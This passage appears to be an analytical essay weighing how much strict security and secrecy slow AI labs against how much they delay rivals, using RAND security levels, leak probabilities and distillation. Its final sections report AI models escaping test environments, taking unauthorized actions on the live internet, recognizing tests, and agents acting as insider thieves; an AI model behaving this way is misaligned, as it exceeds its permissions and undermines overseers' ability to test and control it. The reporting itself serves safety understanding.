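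The study describes the slowdown without giving percentages. It draws on 20 experts, who disagreed about whether the highest security levels were worth their cost, though neither side generally denied the need for strong security or its expense. The list of the experts' specialties has only one entry each for AI research and AI safety, compared with four each for security engineering and security leadership. The group could therefore judge threats much better than it could judge what researchers would lose.

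Other advocates of the highest security level, Level 5, also treat the slowdown as a serious problem. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for "productivity-optimised" standards for AI data centers in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, wants labs to reach Level 5 while staying productive and competitive. Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress.

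Forecasts of how long it takes to install such security are easier to find than estimates of how much it slows people afterward. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expects that a lab would need about 12 months to raise the security of its weights from the third level to the fifth, even as a top government priority. According to AI Lab Watch, doing so in much less than two years would probably be prohibitively expensive. A lab can spend those months preparing without yet working under the strictest rules, so they are not months of lost research.

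AI Lab Watch predicts that the fifth level would slow development enough to make a company that adopts it alone less competitive. The military comparison suggests why. Guarding against theft slows a lab's own work, but it slows only those rivals that would have stolen from it. If the lab's closest competitor is another American company that does its own research instead of stealing, the lab mostly just falls behind. The blog therefore says the leading developers should raise their security together.

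In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that labs must tighten security before their weights become dangerous, because they are already developing the methods that will produce dangerous models. That is a good argument for starting early, but it does not show that a lab should begin with its strictest compartments, which would hinder the research it wants to protect.

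### A 10 percent slowdown and a four-month gap

If secrecy slows a lab by 10 percent for a year, the lab loses 1.2 months of progress, so secrecy widens its lead only if the follower loses more than that. A follower moving at nine-tenths of the lab's pace would again have to slow by about 11 percent for the lab to break even.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. If a closed lab would otherwise keep a four-month lead over its open competitors, slowing by a tenth while they keep their pace would cut that lead to 2.8 months after a year.

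But those four months are the gap between the best open models and the best closed ones, and the leading lab's nearest rival is usually another company that keeps its models closed. That rival may be only weeks behind, in which case 1.2 months could be the whole lead. Labs also use new models internally before releasing them, so a comparison of public models can miss part of a lead. And secrecy explains only some of the four-month gap, since the biggest closed labs also have a lot of computing power.

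The RAND figures allow a rough estimate of what a rival loses by using old methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which equals 1.5 doublings of computing power a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, or another 2.3 doublings a year.

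Suppose a rival can buy chips as usual but its methods are always six months out of date. It is missing 0.75 of a doubling, which puts it about 2.4 months behind at a total of 3.8 doublings a year. A six-month embargo like DeepMind's could not delay a rival much longer than this, because the estimate assumes that the embargo covers every important method and that the rival discovers nothing itself.

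By the same calculation, the harm to the lab is also smaller. If secrecy slows its work on methods by a tenth but doesn't affect its supply of chips, the lab loses about half a month of progress in a year instead of 1.2 months.

However, keeping a rival's methods six months out of date gives the lab a fixed advantage of 2.4 months, while the time lost to the slowdown adds up every year. If the lab loses half a month a year, the advantage lasts about five years, and if it loses 1.2 months a year, the advantage lasts two. A rival that mostly copies the lab would slow down too, so the advantage would last longer.

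These are only illustrations, and the data on methods end in 2023. They suggest that a lab can more easily justify withholding papers, which hardly slows its own researchers, than dividing those researchers into compartments.

### Stolen weights work without a factory

Tacit knowledge protected Russian jet engines even from Chinese engineers who could take them apart, but it does not protect a trained model. A thief with the weights and enough chips can use the model almost immediately without knowing how to train one.

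Stolen methods are more like stolen blueprints. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these methods are worth little to a group without computing power, data and good engineers. A group with all three can use a stolen method in every model it trains afterward, so the method may eventually be worth more to it than a single set of weights.

Weights are also easier to guard. Dean compares two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of important secrets, about half a page of text. That makes the weights two billion times larger, although Dean puts the ratio at about a million. A lab can limit how much data leaves its buildings so that stealing the weights takes months, but it can't do much to stop an employee from leaving with half a page memorized.

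The risk of a leak depends partly on how many employees have access to a lab's secrets. Dean expected about 2,000 people at the leading American lab to have broad access to recent secrets through 2026, then a cut to 200 during 2027 and to about 100 by the end of that year. He assumed, based partly on the Manhattan Project, that at most about 1 percent of such employees would be spies or people acting under pressure. If each of 200 people independently had a 1 percent chance of being one, the chance of at least one such person would be 87 percent. With 100 people, it would be 63 percent.

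So even a drastic cut might leave a spy in place. It would reduce the number of spies and perhaps what each could see, but it would also cut 1,800 people off from recent results, including some who would have had useful ideas about them. Dean expected AI to be doing much of the research by then, which would make the loss smaller.

### Rivals can hire the staff and question the model

An AI researcher can legally move to a competitor, whereas a physicist on the Manhattan Project could not resign and join the German project. Even a researcher who takes no files will remember which experiments failed. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that forbid people to work for a competitor. The experts in the RAND study thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees.

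Secrecy about methods may therefore protect a lab least from its nearest American rival, which can openly hire the lab's researchers. It may give more protection from a foreign lab that has trouble recruiting them, although that lab may have help from a government's spies. Compartments limit what departing researchers know, but only by keeping the same information from them while they still work for the lab.

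Rivals can also learn from a model that a lab sells access to. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without seeing the first model's weights or training methods. Weapons offer no close comparison because militaries don't sell the public access to them. A lab can look for suspicious customers and limit how much they use, but a competitor posing as a customer can also get useful answers.

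OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers, and DeepSeek had not commented when The Decoder reported the allegation. According to the RAND study, DeepSeek's models did about as well as leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with a tenth or less of the computing power and budget. The study attributes this partly to new methods, including distillation. But DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and outside analysts think the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. The case doesn't show how much more time or money DeepSeek would have needed without OpenAI's answers, if it used them.

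A new product can also reveal that an idea works, as the bombing of Hiroshima did. Once a lab sells a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, rivals know that the approach is worth trying. But they may learn nothing from the model about a small improvement in the lab's training methods.

### AI agents on both sides of the fence

Military secrecy mostly restricted people, but at AI labs, AI systems now do part of the work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes a "large majority" of the code the company adopts. Anthropic thinks this makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

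This puts a rough upper limit on how much strict security could slow a lab by restricting its researchers' use of AI. If a rule kept them from using AI at all, a lab that AI makes almost twice as fast would lose almost half its speed, and one that AI makes 1.5 times as fast would lose a third. Few rules would go that far. RAND's fourth security level forbids coding assistants that run on outside machines, but a lab can run its own model inside the protected network.

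Agents could also make compartments less harmful. Feynman's computing group worked better after it learned what its calculations were for. A lab can explain the whole problem to an agent without telling another employee. An agent that could read every team's results might also notice that one team had already solved another's problem and pass the solution on, much as Pentagon officials passed an idea between the two stealth teams.

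But an agent with that much access could undo the compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant might show secret work to an employee without permission to see it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* counts AI systems themselves among the possible thieves. Two hundred copies of one model probably share the same faults, so a trick that works on one may work on them all, whereas the risks from 200 employees are largely separate.

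### Restricted models and absent users

A lab may withhold its strongest model to prevent misuse, make distillation harder or finish testing. Anthropic's generally available models, such as Claude Fable 5, have safeguards that block requests to write malicious software, but the company gives some partners access to Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Preventing misuse is a good reason for such limits even if they don't extend the lab's lead.

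The US Navy hid its magnetic exploder from the whole fleet, so almost nobody used it before the war. A lab's employees, by contrast, use its unreleased models every day and find many of their faults. But they mostly write software and do AI research, so they are less likely to notice how a model fails in a hospital or an accounting firm. Selling a weaker model to the public helps the lab find the stronger model's faults only if both models share them.

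Outside testers could fill part of this gap, but they often get little time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they sometimes have days instead of weeks, and that several groups may share one connection with a usage cap. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in 200 runs, but will almost certainly appear in 5,000. Models can also recognize tests, so repeating the same test is not always enough.

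The incidents of 2026 show how useful outsiders can be. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July took place in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. These tests also created risks, because the testers used models with reduced safeguards and some of the environments were badly configured.

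Employees can also overlook warnings they already have. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments. The Navy's testers made a similar mistake when they trusted a faulty depth recorder over test shots fired through nets. Giving more people access doesn't guarantee that managers will listen, though a fault is harder to dismiss when several independent groups have seen it.

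Sharing failures may be the kind of openness that hurts a lab least. Anthropic began the search that uncovered its three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then used published details of the OpenAI case to build simulations for testing other models. OpenAI helped a competitor find a serious problem without giving away its weights or explaining how to train a better model.
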